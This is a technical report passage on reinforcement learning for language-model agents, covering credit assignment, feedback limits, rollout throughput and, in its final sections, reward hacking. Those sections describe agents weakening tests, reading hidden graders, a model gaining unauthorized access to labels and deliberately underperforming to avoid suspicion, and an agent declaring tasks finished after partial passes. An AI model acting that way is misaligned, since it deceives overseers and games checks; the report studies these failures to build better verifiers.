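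In a search agent's training run, Ren and colleagues found that differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in a critic's estimates within a rollout. The estimates varied much less between tokens in the same turn. This is a reason to prefer turn-level credit over token-level credit, but it doesn't show that the critic's estimates were right.

### How much an outcome can teach

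The calculations so far concern one way of using outcomes. Learning theory also asks how many episodes the best possible algorithm would need. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, compared long episodes with contextual bandits, which are problems where the learner sees a situation, makes one decision and receives a reward. Other researchers had conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow in proportion to their length, $H$. The algorithm of Zhang, Ji and Du comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy's reward after about

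$$\frac{SA}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{S^2A}{\epsilon}$$

episodes, where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. Length enters only through logarithmic factors, which the formula leaves out. When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the first term dominates and matches what a bandit needs.

The result holds for a finite set of states, the same transition rules at every step and a total reward of at most 1. A language-model agent with a pass-or-fail reward meets the last condition but fits the others poorly. If its state is the whole transcript, it never returns to an earlier state, and even two possible replies per turn give $2^{60}\approx10^{18}$ transcripts after 60 turns. The formula then doesn't grow directly with $H$, but $S$ grows exponentially with $H$. The algorithm also encourages the learner to try actions it is uncertain about, which GRPO does not do.

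Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether a learner needs a reward for every step or only the total. They start with $n$ recorded episodes, each labelled with its total reward. They then fit a model $\hat r$ of the reward for each step, so that its values add up to the recorded totals, and pass these step rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. If $J(\pi)$ is the true value of a policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its value under the fitted rewards, then with high probability

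$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|\mathcal R|}{n}}.$$

$\mathcal R$ is the set of reward models considered, and $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ reaches the state and takes the action to how often the recorded policy did. The learner therefore needs data about each state and action, but not about each complete sequence of them. For example, if $\pi$ is twice as likely as the recorded policy to take a certain action at each of 60 steps, and actions don't affect which states come next, $C$ is 2, while the ratio for the whole sequence of those actions is $2^{60}$.

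The main difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. A fitted model might overrate the first half of an episode, underrate the second half by the same amount, and still predict the total correctly. The proof relies on many episodes passing through the same state, so that their earlier and later parts occur in different combinations. An error in one part is then added to different errors in the other, and the predicted totals no longer match the actual ones.

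When the state is the whole text, each state has only one past, so the overlap disappears. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then becomes essentially the ratio for the whole sequence. This makes the theorem least useful for mathematics rollouts, where the state is usually described as the whole text. In a repair sandbox, two rollouts can reach the same files by different routes, so a reward model could benefit from overlap if it reads the files rather than only the transcript.

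The theorem also requires the set $\mathcal R$ to contain the true reward and the total to be a sum of step rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that, for recorded data, using totals instead of step rewards adds a factor of $H$. But if success requires every step to succeed, the data needed can grow as $2^H$, even when the recordings cover every state and action well. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a learner that interacts with the environment can learn efficiently from final rewards under suitable conditions, but in some problems it needs exponentially more data than it would with step rewards.

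A long episode can be like a combination lock with 20 two-way choices that must all be right. Random attempts would open it about once in a million tries, whereas feedback on each choice would reveal the combination after one attempt. A pretrained model starts much better off, since 95% accuracy per turn is enough to complete about one 60-turn attempt in 20.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical gap between outcome and step rewards probably comes from the algorithms. At least under their assumptions, outcomes can contain enough information to assign credit, but GRPO doesn't use it to distinguish between turns within a rollout because it gives them all equal credit. Training a critic on the same outcomes is an attempt to make that distinction.

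### Self-Credit: asking the model which turns mattered

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), developed at Meta, tested finer credit on search agents that could take up to 100 turns. The method keeps GRPO's outcome reward and adds no critic.

As in SUPO, the agent continues from its own summary when the context fills up, here at 16,384 tokens. It is also prompted to cite the decisive turns, usually two to five. After its final answer, the agent writes another summary so that it can also cite turns from the last part of the rollout.

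A model could game this by citing every turn, so the method compares citations across the 16 rollouts of the same question. Two searches match if at least 60% of the distinct documents they returned appear in both results. Two page openings match if they opened the same document. Each cited turn then gets a weight that multiplies the rollout's GRPO advantage.

| The cited turn is in | Rollouts that cited a matching turn, including this one | Weight |
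|---|---|---|
| A success | Two or more successes, no failures | 2.5 |
| A success | One success, no failures | 1.5 |
| A success | At least one failure | 1 |
| A failure | Two or more failures, no successes | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| A failure | Any other combination | 1 |

Self-Credit leaves uncited turns with a weight of 1. If 4 of the 16 rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73. A turn that at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite then gets a credit of 4.33, while an uncited turn in the same rollout still gets 1.73. Self-Credit therefore adjusts equal credit without replacing it, and a wasted turn in a successful rollout still earns positive credit.

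Yin and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 747 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches over a fixed collection of documents, and tested them on another 83. They trained Gemma4-E4B, a smaller model from Google, on a separate set of research questions and tested it on GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, two tests that involve searching the live web. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

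| Method | Summarizes? | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B | GAIA | xBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No | 10.8 | 3.6 | 23.4 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | No | 33.3 | 27.7 | 34.3 | 11.3 |
| GiGPO | No | 38.2 | 26.1 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| SUPO | Yes | 36.9 | 32.1 | 27.2 | 6.3 |
| Self-Credit | Yes | 47.0 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 16.7 |

Self-Credit beat GRPO in every column, but credit was not the only difference between them. GRPO had no summaries, and its 32-billion-parameter model averaged 13 turns per test question, compared with 39 for Self-Credit. SUPO is a better comparison because it also trains the agent to summarize but gives every turn equal credit. At 32 billion parameters, SUPO averaged 41 turns, about the same as Self-Credit, yet Self-Credit scored 10.1 points higher. This is the clearest evidence in the study that equal credit lowers scores in long episodes. The 8.5-point gap with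 the 8-billion-parameter model is harder to attribute to credit alone, because SUPO's agent took only 13 turns, compared with 38 for Self-Credit.

Finer credit doesn't always help. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from matching states, scored 4.9 points above GRPO with the larger Qwen model and 1.6 points below it with the smaller one. On GAIA it scored 21 points below GRPO and 10 below the untrained model. Yin and colleagues used GiGPO's official code, which grouped turns by the similarity of their observation text. They set its discount to 0.95, so a success 60 turns away counted for about 5% of its full value. The discount may have encouraged the agent to stop early. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged fewer than seven turns and never opened a document containing the answer to any of the 83 questions.

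Changing parts of Self-Credit shows how much depends on the choice of turns. These scores are for BrowseComp-Plus.

| Version | 32B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.0 | 40.6 |
| Extra credit for all cited turns in successes, no comparison across rollouts | 41.0 | 28.9 |
| No extra penalty for turns cited only by failures | 34.9 | 26.5 |
| Comparison applied to all turns, cited or not | 42.2 | 27.7 |
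| Randomly chosen turns in place of cited ones | 38.6 | 32.5 |

When the turns were chosen at random, the method did about as well as SUPO, so larger weights alone don't explain its advantage. Without the extra penalty for failures, it did worse than SUPO with both models. Yin and colleagues report that the smaller model then searched too much and failed to commit to an answer, probably because the extra credit encouraged this. Finer credit can therefore be worse than equal credit when it rewards the wrong behaviour.

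The test set has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points, and GiGPO's lead over GRPO with the larger model is about four questions. A score near 40% has a standard error of about five points from the choice of questions alone, and repeating the training doesn't reduce that error.

Yin and colleagues also assume that turns contribute independently to the result, which they acknowledge is an approximation, since an agent can't open a document until a search has found it. Their experiment, like other search experiments, involves no changing state. In program repair, the same command can have different effects depending on earlier edits, so the method would need a new rule for matching turns.

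### What the published comparisons leave out

Counting the many papers that report a credit method beating equal credit is a poor way to settle the question. Zhang audited 42 papers that propose credit-assignment methods. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents or multi-agent systems. Another seven repeated only the evaluation, which can't show how much results vary between training runs, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty.

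Of the 42 papers, 40 included a comparison with whole-episode credit. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget, and only 21 gave a direct figure for the extra resources their credit method used. As a result, a reader often can't tell whether a method is better or just had a luckier run or a larger budget. Missing information doesn't mean that a method fails, and the 42 papers are not a random sample of the field.

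Comparing methods requires repeated training runs because results can vary widely between runs. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's results had a standard deviation of 11.1 points. If two methods both varied that much, reliably detecting a true difference of five points would take about 77 training runs of each. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about five runs of each would be enough.

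### An experiment at matched cost

Zhang considers it an open question whether a fixed amount of computing is better spent on many rollouts with equal credit or on fewer rollouts with precise credit. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes the better choice as episodes get longer, but found no paper that tests this systematically.

Equal credit may or may not fail in long episodes, because the more precise alternatives can take much more compute. Suppose a trainer restores the state of a 60-turn repair at six evenly spaced turns and samples nine endings from each. The endings average about 30 turns, so they add up to 1,620 turns, or 27 full rollouts. For each rollout scored this way, equal credit could train on 28, which would cut the variance of its noise by a factor of 28. The precise method would score only six turns, each with considerable error. A critic avoids the extra endings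 but takes compute to train.

A fair test of equal credit against turn-level credit would give each method the same total budget for generating text, running environments and training any critic. Both would use the same starting model, tasks, verifier, clipping rule and way of averaging the loss over tokens. The equal-credit method should include the stabilizing measures that already work for it, such as filtering out groups with little variation in reward. Each method would need similar tuning effort and enough training runs to measure the variation between runs. A further control would shuffle the turn credits within each rollout, to check that any benefit comes from crediting the right turns.

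The tasks should vary the number of important decisions separately from the number of routine turns. If the trainer can save and restore the sandbox, it can measure which turns are important by trying other actions from the same state. Actions should have lasting consequences in some tasks but not in others with just as many turns. Otherwise the test would again mix the effect of length with the effect of state.

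Shen and colleagues' planning problems would be a good starting point, because a solver could calculate how much each action lowers the best achievable result. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantages, including the solver's, can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Using the solver's advantages as rewards in the version with all numbers revealed would show how much nearly perfect credit can help before anyone has to estimate it.

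If equal credit matched the other methods at every episode length when the compute it saves was used for more rollouts, it would be the better choice because it is simpler. If it fell further behind as routine turns were added, that would support Pernot and Retault's explanation. If it fell behind only when actions had lasting consequences, the problem would be the changing state of the environment, and results from search agents would not reliably apply to program repair.

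## What limits learning: feedback, interaction or environments?

Researchers use at least four measures to compare training methods at equal resources: the number of rollouts, the tokens the model generates, the time spent running environments, and the number of distinct tasks. The table shows all four for a batch of short mathematics answers and a batch of software repairs, each with 16 tasks and eight rollouts per task. Each answer is assumed to take 1,000 tokens. Each repair is assumed to take 130,000 tokens, 45% of them from the environment, and to run 60 commands of two seconds each.

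| Measure | Mathematics | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 128 | 128 |
| Distinct tasks | 16 | 16 |
| Generated tokens | 128,000 | 9.2 million |
| Environment time, added over all sandboxes | Almost none | 4.3 hours |

Both batches return 128 results, but the repairs take about 72 times as many generated tokens. A method can also use less of one resource and more of another. A simulated website, for instance, reduces interaction with real websites but adds model calls. Researchers disagree about what limits agents most: too little feedback per rollout, too few rollouts per hour, or too little variety in the environments.

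### How much one result can teach

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin flip. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy of a pass/fail reward is 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 50%, the model therefore gets one bit from a 1,000-token answer or a 130,000-token episode. At a 1% success rate, it needs about 1.6 million tokens of those long episodes to get one bit.

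If reinforcement learning supplies little information, a small set of parameters should be enough to hold it. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so the results carried at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. The smallest version of LoRA added 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, and training only those worked as well as training the whole model. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts. The LoRA experiment shows that a small set of added parameters is enough for this kind of training, but it doesn't measure how much information the model absorbed.

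Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares these figures with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimates that each token supplies up to 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits later. An agent that generates a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded gets less than a millionth of a bit per token. In a talk hosted by AI Engineer, a Cursor speaker described rollouts of about this length, with hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens and hundreds of tool calls.

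Ord treats these figures as upper limits, since a model may not learn everything in the data. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, and much of the information in web text has little value. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning still works well on the tasks it targets but produces less general ability than pretraining did.

The one-bit ceiling fits mathematics better than stateful environments. In a mathematics rollout, only the reward comes from outside the model, whereas in a sandbox the replies to commands also carry information. GRPO doesn't train the model to predict those replies, but they still affect the update because each action's gradient depends on the text before it.

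*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, replies to Ord that the few bits in a reward concern exactly what the trainer wants, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with completing a given task. The post notes that reinforcement learning can bring large gains in as few as ten updates, but only if pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour.

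A task can require little information and still take many rollouts. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely approaches to a problem, and only one works. Identifying it takes ten bits. But a random attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and its outcome provides only about 0.011 bits on average, so finding the approach takes about a thousand attempts.

The post also argues, less convincingly, that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation computes a loss on every token. Imitating fresh successes has the same gradient as reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. The model wrote the rollouts itself, so learning which ones succeeded still adds at most one bit per rollout. The difference more likely comes from the baseline, which lets the model learn from failures too.

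Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) that the data behind this estimate are thin. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether scarce feedback is why reinforcement learning needs so much more compute.

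### When every attempt fails

At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain only failures, and GRPO learns nothing from them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that run simulated businesses. Larger groups don't produce more successes per rollout. At 1%, 64 rollouts contain 0.64 successes on average, whether they form one group or eight.

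The scores in these groups contain little to learn from. If a group has a 92% chance of all eight rollouts failing, seeing them fail provides only 0.12 bits of information. The larger waste is the tokens used to generate the rollouts, about a million per group for software repair. Better use of the scores can't make up for much of that waste, so it is more promising to make success more likely or to learn from more of each rollout than its score.

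### Time spent waiting

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed each part of training Qwen3-8B on software repair with 32 GPUs and batches of 128. Steps without sandbox failures averaged 366 seconds. Generating text took 54% of that time, updating the model 23% and starting the sandboxes 15%. Even if sandboxes started instantly, such a step would be only 1.17 times as fast.

When sandboxes failed to start properly, the average step took 513 seconds, and starting them accounted for 78% of the rollout time. In Alibaba's production runs, such failures happened about once in ten steps. At the durations above, failures at that rate would lengthen the average step by only 4%.

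Variation between rollouts can slow training more. Sandboxes usually start quickly but can take hundreds of seconds when many of them download software at once. In a production job on more than 3,000 GPUs, the longest rollout in a step had over 40 times the average number of turns. The GPUs that update the model were idle for up to 62% of a step because too few rollouts had finished. Gao and colleagues estimate that eliminating this idle time would cut training time by 22%.

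Delays also add up within a rollout, because the agent must wait for each reply before acting again. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProRL Agent* that tool calls can take longer than text generation when hundreds of agents run at once. Scoring the result takes from a few milliseconds to several minutes.

RollArt trains asynchronously and lets each rollout proceed at its own pace. In a test with artificial delays averaging ten seconds per turn, this independent pacing made steps 1.23 times as fast when delays varied little and 2.27 times as fast when they varied widely. RollArt also assigns tasks to the chips that suit them. Agents with many turns repeatedly process a growing history, which suits chips with more computing power, while long mathematics answers suit chips with faster memory. Overall, training steps were 2.05 times as fast as in an improved synchronous system, and 1.31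 to 1.35 times as fast as in two asynchronous ones.

Some rewards come from a judge model, which is idle most of the time. Four GPUs reserved for a judge averaged 7.4% utilization. In another test, moving the judge to an on-demand service cut rollout time from 158 to 77 seconds. But the move also increased the number of GPUs generating rollouts from four to eight, which could account for most of the gain.

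RollArt can also start more rollouts than it needs and stop the slowest, which made rollout collection up to 1.62 times as fast on a mathematics task. This could bias training towards strategies that finish quickly, an effect the speed test did not measure. Apart from this risk, these changes give a trainer more rollouts per hour without changing how much the model learns from each.

### Reusing older rollouts

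A trainer can save both tokens and environment time by using rollouts from earlier versions of the model. RollArt limits their age. With a limit of one, it discards any rollout that began more than one model version ago. Gao and colleagues tried limits from one to six. With the best limit for each model, the system discarded fewer rollouts than with a limit of one, so steps ran up to 1.22 times as fast. With a 32-billion-parameter model, a limit of two sped up early learning, but the model reached the target score slightly later than with a limit of one.

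Before language models, game-playing agents often learned from large stores of old data. The reply to Ord suggests that they could tolerate the resulting bias because they began with almost no knowledge, whereas an update in the wrong direction can do more harm to a pretrained model. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the instability that Hou and colleagues saw with stale tokens. ArCHer reused old turns successfully, but it used them to train its critic. Reusing a rollout adds no new result, so it helps most when new interactions are hard to collect and a lack of feedback is not the main limit.

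### Starting near the goal

Suppose a task needs ten correct actions and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. If it starts from the beginning, it succeeds 0.6% of the time, so only about 5% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If it starts with two actions left, it succeeds 36% of the time, and 97% of groups contain both successes and failures.

In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a curriculum that starts training near the end of a recorded successful run. Once the model reliably finishes from there, they move the starting point back a few actions, and they repeat this until the model can solve most tasks from the beginning. The recording covers only one route, so a second stage trains the model on states it reaches by itself.

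The model makes several attempts at the first few actions from each starting point, and the trainer then samples several endings from every state reached. The trainer credits the first actions in each attempt with the success rate of the endings from the state they reach, minus the average across attempts. Suppose three of four attempts reach a state where 25% of endings succeed, and the fourth reaches one where 75% do. The average is 37.5%, so the first actions get $-0.125$ in each of the first three attempts and $+0.375$ in the fourth. The trainer compares each ending only with others from the same state.

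A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way solved 90.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 80.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% for GiGPO. CRPS, an earlier method that also starts near the goal, reached 83.0% and 61.0%, so the starting point alone doesn't explain the improvement. Du and colleagues took the comparison figures from other papers and tested only one trained model for each task and model size. Their method needs a successful run for every training task and a way to return the environment to states along that run.

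### Trying different strategies

When there are no successful runs to start from, a trainer can try to make the attempts more varied. Sampling actions more randomly often adds little variety. For example, an agent operating a phone may tap slightly different points on the same button.

In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) have the model write a short strategy before each action. They sample the strategy with more randomness than the action, so the model tries different strategies across attempts. In some attempts, they also show the model a strategy that failed earlier and instruct it to criticize that strategy and try something else.

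Before training, the model solved 69% of the difficult programming problems in the training set at least once in 2,048 attempts. After strategy-guided training, its success rate on single attempts was 73%, compared with 64% for the best of the other training methods. It had therefore learned to solve some problems that it had failed in every attempt before training. The table shows success rates on new tasks.

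| Environment | Untrained | GRPO | Strategy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone apps (AndroidWorld) | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household tasks | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Simulated apps (AppWorld) | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

These gains require extra tokens, because the agent writes a strategy at every step. The training curves compare methods by number of updates, so they don't show which method improves most per token or per hour. The method also barely helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which was probably too weak to generate useful strategies.

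### More tasks, or better ones

The AppWorld agents trained on only 36 tasks. Better exploration on those same tasks raised success on new tasks by 17 points over GRPO, so a shortage of training tasks did not explain GRPO's lower success rate.

In other cases, the choice of tasks mattered a lot. A model did far better in the simulated shop after training in Shen and colleagues' environments than after training in EnvScaler's, and an agent trained in DreamGym did worse without its supply of new tasks. Both results concern which tasks the model saw, so they don't show that a larger number of similar tasks would help.

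A trainer can also get more feedback from each rollout by choosing carefully among its existing tasks. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) samples each task in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)}+0.05$, where $\hat v$ is the task's estimated success rate. A task with a 50% success rate comes up almost four times as often as one with a 1% success rate. The drawback is that this leaves the hardest tasks for later.

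### Finding the limit in a particular run

Developers can find out what limits a run by changing one resource at a time and measuring success on new tasks.

| Change | What stays the same | If success rises clearly, the limit was |
|---|---|---|
| Replace pass-or-fail rewards with accurate partial credit | Tasks and rollouts | Feedback |
| Run twice as many rollouts per task | Tasks and reward | Amount of interaction |
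| Use twice as many varied tasks, with half the rollouts on each | Total rollouts | Variety of environments |
| Make the sandboxes faster | Total hours | Environment time |

Two routine measurements would help show which change to try first. The first is the share of groups with mixed results, and how often the model solves each task in, say, 1,000 attempts. If the model never solves a task, it probably needs a better starting point or a different strategy, not more of the same attempts. The second is the time spent on generation, environments, scoring and updates, including how long each waits for the others. Reports of sample efficiency should also give all four measures of resource use, since a method that needs half as many rollouts may need twice as many tokens.

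### Learning from services that cannot be reset

On a live service, each request arrives once and changes what comes after it, so the trainer can't collect a group of attempts from the same starting state. The policy gradient is still correct on average, but the trainer needs another baseline or enough data to average out the noise.

Cursor has used the second option for Tab, a model that suggests code edits as programmers type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, $-0.25$ for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it is worth

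$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

Cursor's Tab model learns to make suggestions that users are at least 25% likely to accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can deploy a new version and collect its data in about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Each suggestion is a single short decision, so these results provide little evidence about credit assignment in long episodes.

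Cursor later trained Composer from live use as well. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle of about five hours that uses billions of tokens from user interactions. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the current model, but the reward is still noisy enough to require large batches. In A/B tests on live users, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, though Cursor does not state the baseline. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work for hours before returning to the user.

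A developer with less traffic needs a better baseline. Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of the success rate for each task and update it after each attempt:

$$A=r-\hat v,\qquad \hat v\leftarrow\hat v+\eta\,(r-\hat v).$$

Here $r$ is the result and $\eta$ determines how quickly old results lose weight in the estimate, which they do faster when the model has changed more. If the estimate is 0.25, a success gets an advantage of $+0.75$ and a failure $-0.25$, as in a GRPO group with two successes out of eight. The method then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 3.4 points higher than GRPO on five mathematics tests. In a simulation of agents with widely varying rollout times, it processed 4.35 times as much data per hour. Hou and colleagues got no improvement from a plain average of each task's last eight results, so the way the estimate adapts may matter.

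Estimating the model's average result on a task requires repeated attempts at that task, but a live request may never recur. The trainer can instead subtract the average result of the whole batch, but this ignores differences in difficulty. If the batch average is 50%, a success on a task that the model solves 90% of the time gets an advantage of $+0.5$, compared with $+0.1$ if the task's own average is subtracted. The average squared advantage on that task is 0.25 instead of 0.09, which makes the update noisier. A critic can estimate the difficulty of a new request if it has trained on enough similar ones.

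Other methods create the missing comparisons after the live attempt. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) addresses personal assistants whose live attempts rarely succeed. A second model first builds demonstrations and checks in an environment that they work, and the assistant learns to imitate them. The system then finds the earliest faulty step in a failed attempt, repairs it, and trains on the contrast between the original and repaired versions.

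In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) save a copy of the user's workspace before the agent begins. The user evaluates only the live attempt. Later, when computing power is idle, the agent makes more attempts in separate copies of the workspace. The model scores these attempts using criteria based on the user's feedback, and a GRPO-style update compares them with one another.

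The comparison leaves out the user's own score because the user and the model may score on different scales. Suppose a user gives the live attempt 0.5, and the model gives 0.7 to three attempts that are just as good as the live one. If all four were in a single group, the live attempt would get $-0.15$ and the others $+0.05$.

This method improved two small models more than learning from the live attempts alone, even when both approaches used the same amount of computing. The tests used streams of 1,800 research tasks and 2,000 office tasks. A language model played the user, so the feedback was probably more consistent than a real person's. The method also needs a workspace that the system can copy, such as a folder of documents. It doesn't suit tasks with effects that the system can't copy, such as an order in a real shop or an email that the agent has already sent.

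## Are rewards easier to cheat when the environment has state?

Finer credit and more rollouts help a model find whatever earns reward, including strategies the designer never intended. In examples of such reward hacking earlier in this report, a step scorer rated empty replies highly and a simulated test report accepted invalid patches. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to stop agents from preparing a cheat several turns ahead. Stateful tasks differ from mathematics in several ways that affect how easy cheating is, so it is hard to say whether a changing environment makes it easier.

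### What the agent can reach

Let $V$ be the verifier's rule and $g$ the material it relies on, such as an answer key, a test suite or a set of records. In mathematics the reward for a response $y$ is $V(y,g)$, and the model controls only $y$. In a sandbox, the final state contains the agent's work, $w_T$, and sometimes the grading material too. The reward is then

$$R=V(w_T,\,g_T),$$

and the agent can raise it by improving the work or by changing $g$. A repair agent might weaken a failing test instead of fixing the function.

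Models can also cheat verifiers in environments without state. A guess on a yes-or-no question earns the full reward half the time, and a script that searches for the right number anywhere in a response will pass a response that lists many numbers if the right one is among them. An environment with state gives the model access to more, as the table shows.

| Way to earn reward without doing the task | Single answer | Sandbox that contains its grader | Sandbox with an isolated grader |
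|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, or exploit loose matching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the expected result | No | Yes | No |
| Change the tests | No | Yes | No |
| Falsify records that the verifier trusts | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent can write to them |
| Succeed by damaging something the verifier ignores | No | Yes | Yes |

A model can cheat by reading the grading material without changing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that added an unrelated piece of code to its answer because a hidden grading script in its sandbox checked for it. The paper also recounts a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".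 Write-protecting the grading files would not have prevented either case. These cases were selected, so they show that such cheating is possible but not how often it happens.

### Hard tasks reward cheating more

Suppose a model cheats in a share $p$ of its rollouts, and one parameter $\theta$ sets that share through $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If cheating earns $R_c$ on average and honest attempts earn $R_h$, the expected reward is $J=pR_c+(1-p)R_h$, and

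$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\,(R_c-R_h).$$

If a cheat always works and the model tries it in 1% of rollouts, the gradient towards cheating is about 0.0005 on a task where honest attempts succeed 95% of the time. The gradient is 19 times as large, about 0.0094, on a task where they succeed 5% of the time. Agents often fail at long repairs, so training would favour cheating more strongly there even if the verifier were no easier to cheat than an answer key.

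Long episodes also give the model more chances to find a cheat. If each turn has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing one, a 60-turn episode has a 5.8% chance, compared with 0.1% for a single answer. When one rollout in a group of eight cheats successfully and the other seven fail, the cheating rollout gets an advantage of $+0.875$ without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the same as a real solution would. A filter that keeps groups with varied rewards, which helped stabilize the RAGEN experiments, will also keep this group.

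A higher rate of cheating among agents therefore doesn't show that state is the cause. The rate could also be higher because agents have access to the grader, rarely succeed honestly or search for longer.

### RIVER: auditing generated environments

An agent can sometimes cheat without being clever, because the verifier is wrong. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined the environments from *Tmax*, the terminal-training project described earlier. Without running the sandbox, they checked each environment against a rubric of eight kinds of fault, such as weak verifiers and instructions that don't match the tests. More than 60% had at least one.

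That figure includes faults that make a verifier reject correct work. These discourage good behaviour instead of rewarding bad behaviour, so the figure is not the share an agent could cheat in. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the audit produces both false positives and false negatives.

They then let GPT-5.4 try each remaining task twice and dropped those it failed both times. This left about 3,500 environments, fewer than 30% of the original set. Their method, RIVER, can also add a small penalty for repetitive turns.

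To test the filtering, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using the same starting models, agent software and update rule as *Tmax*. On average, the improvement from reinforcement learning was 106% larger with the filtered tasks than with the full set on Terminal-Bench-Lite, and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Better verifiers may not explain all of this, because the second filter also removed tasks that were too hard, which would have wasted rollouts however good their verifiers were. Yao and colleagues also took the *Tmax* scores from its report instead of repeating that training on their own system.

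An earlier experiment of theirs shows more directly how a reward can go wrong. It used unfiltered environments from another collection, TermiGen, with the reward

$$r=0.5\times(\text{share of tests passed})+0.5\times[\text{all tests passed}],$$

where the bracket is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. An agent that passes nine tests out of ten and stops earns 0.45. During training, the reward rose, and so did the score on similar tasks held out from training. But performance on other terminal benchmarks fell, and the agent's outputs got shorter. From the transcripts, Yao and colleagues concluded that it had mostly learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished. A developer who watched only the training reward and the similar tasks would have seen a successful run.

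When they started from a model that had imitated a wider range of demonstrations, training with the same environments and the same partial reward now improved results on the other benchmarks. They suggest that a model with the skills to solve a task has less need for shortcuts. This agrees with the gradient above, in which a higher $R_h$ reduces the pressure to cheat.

RIVER's extra rewards for good habits gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B's rollouts succeeded more often when the agent checked its work before finishing. Rewarding that habit made the agent check more often but didn't improve its scores, probably because checking went along with success without causing it. A penalty on turns that nearly repeated an earlier command and its output did help.

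### Habits that spread

Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly changes an agent's habits, such as whether it inspects a system before acting or abandons a failing approach, and adds few new technical skills. They used simple classifiers to predict whether a rollout had solved its task. After reinforcement learning, a classifier given the agent's habits ranked a solved task above an unsolved one 74% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given the skills the agent used did so about 55% of the time.

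Habits also carried over between subjects. Training on four of eight subject areas worked about as well as training on all eight. Training on just debugging and systems, with about 800 environments, still improved results in areas such as data processing. If good habits spread between subjects, a habit of exploiting weak tests might too, though these experiments did not test that.

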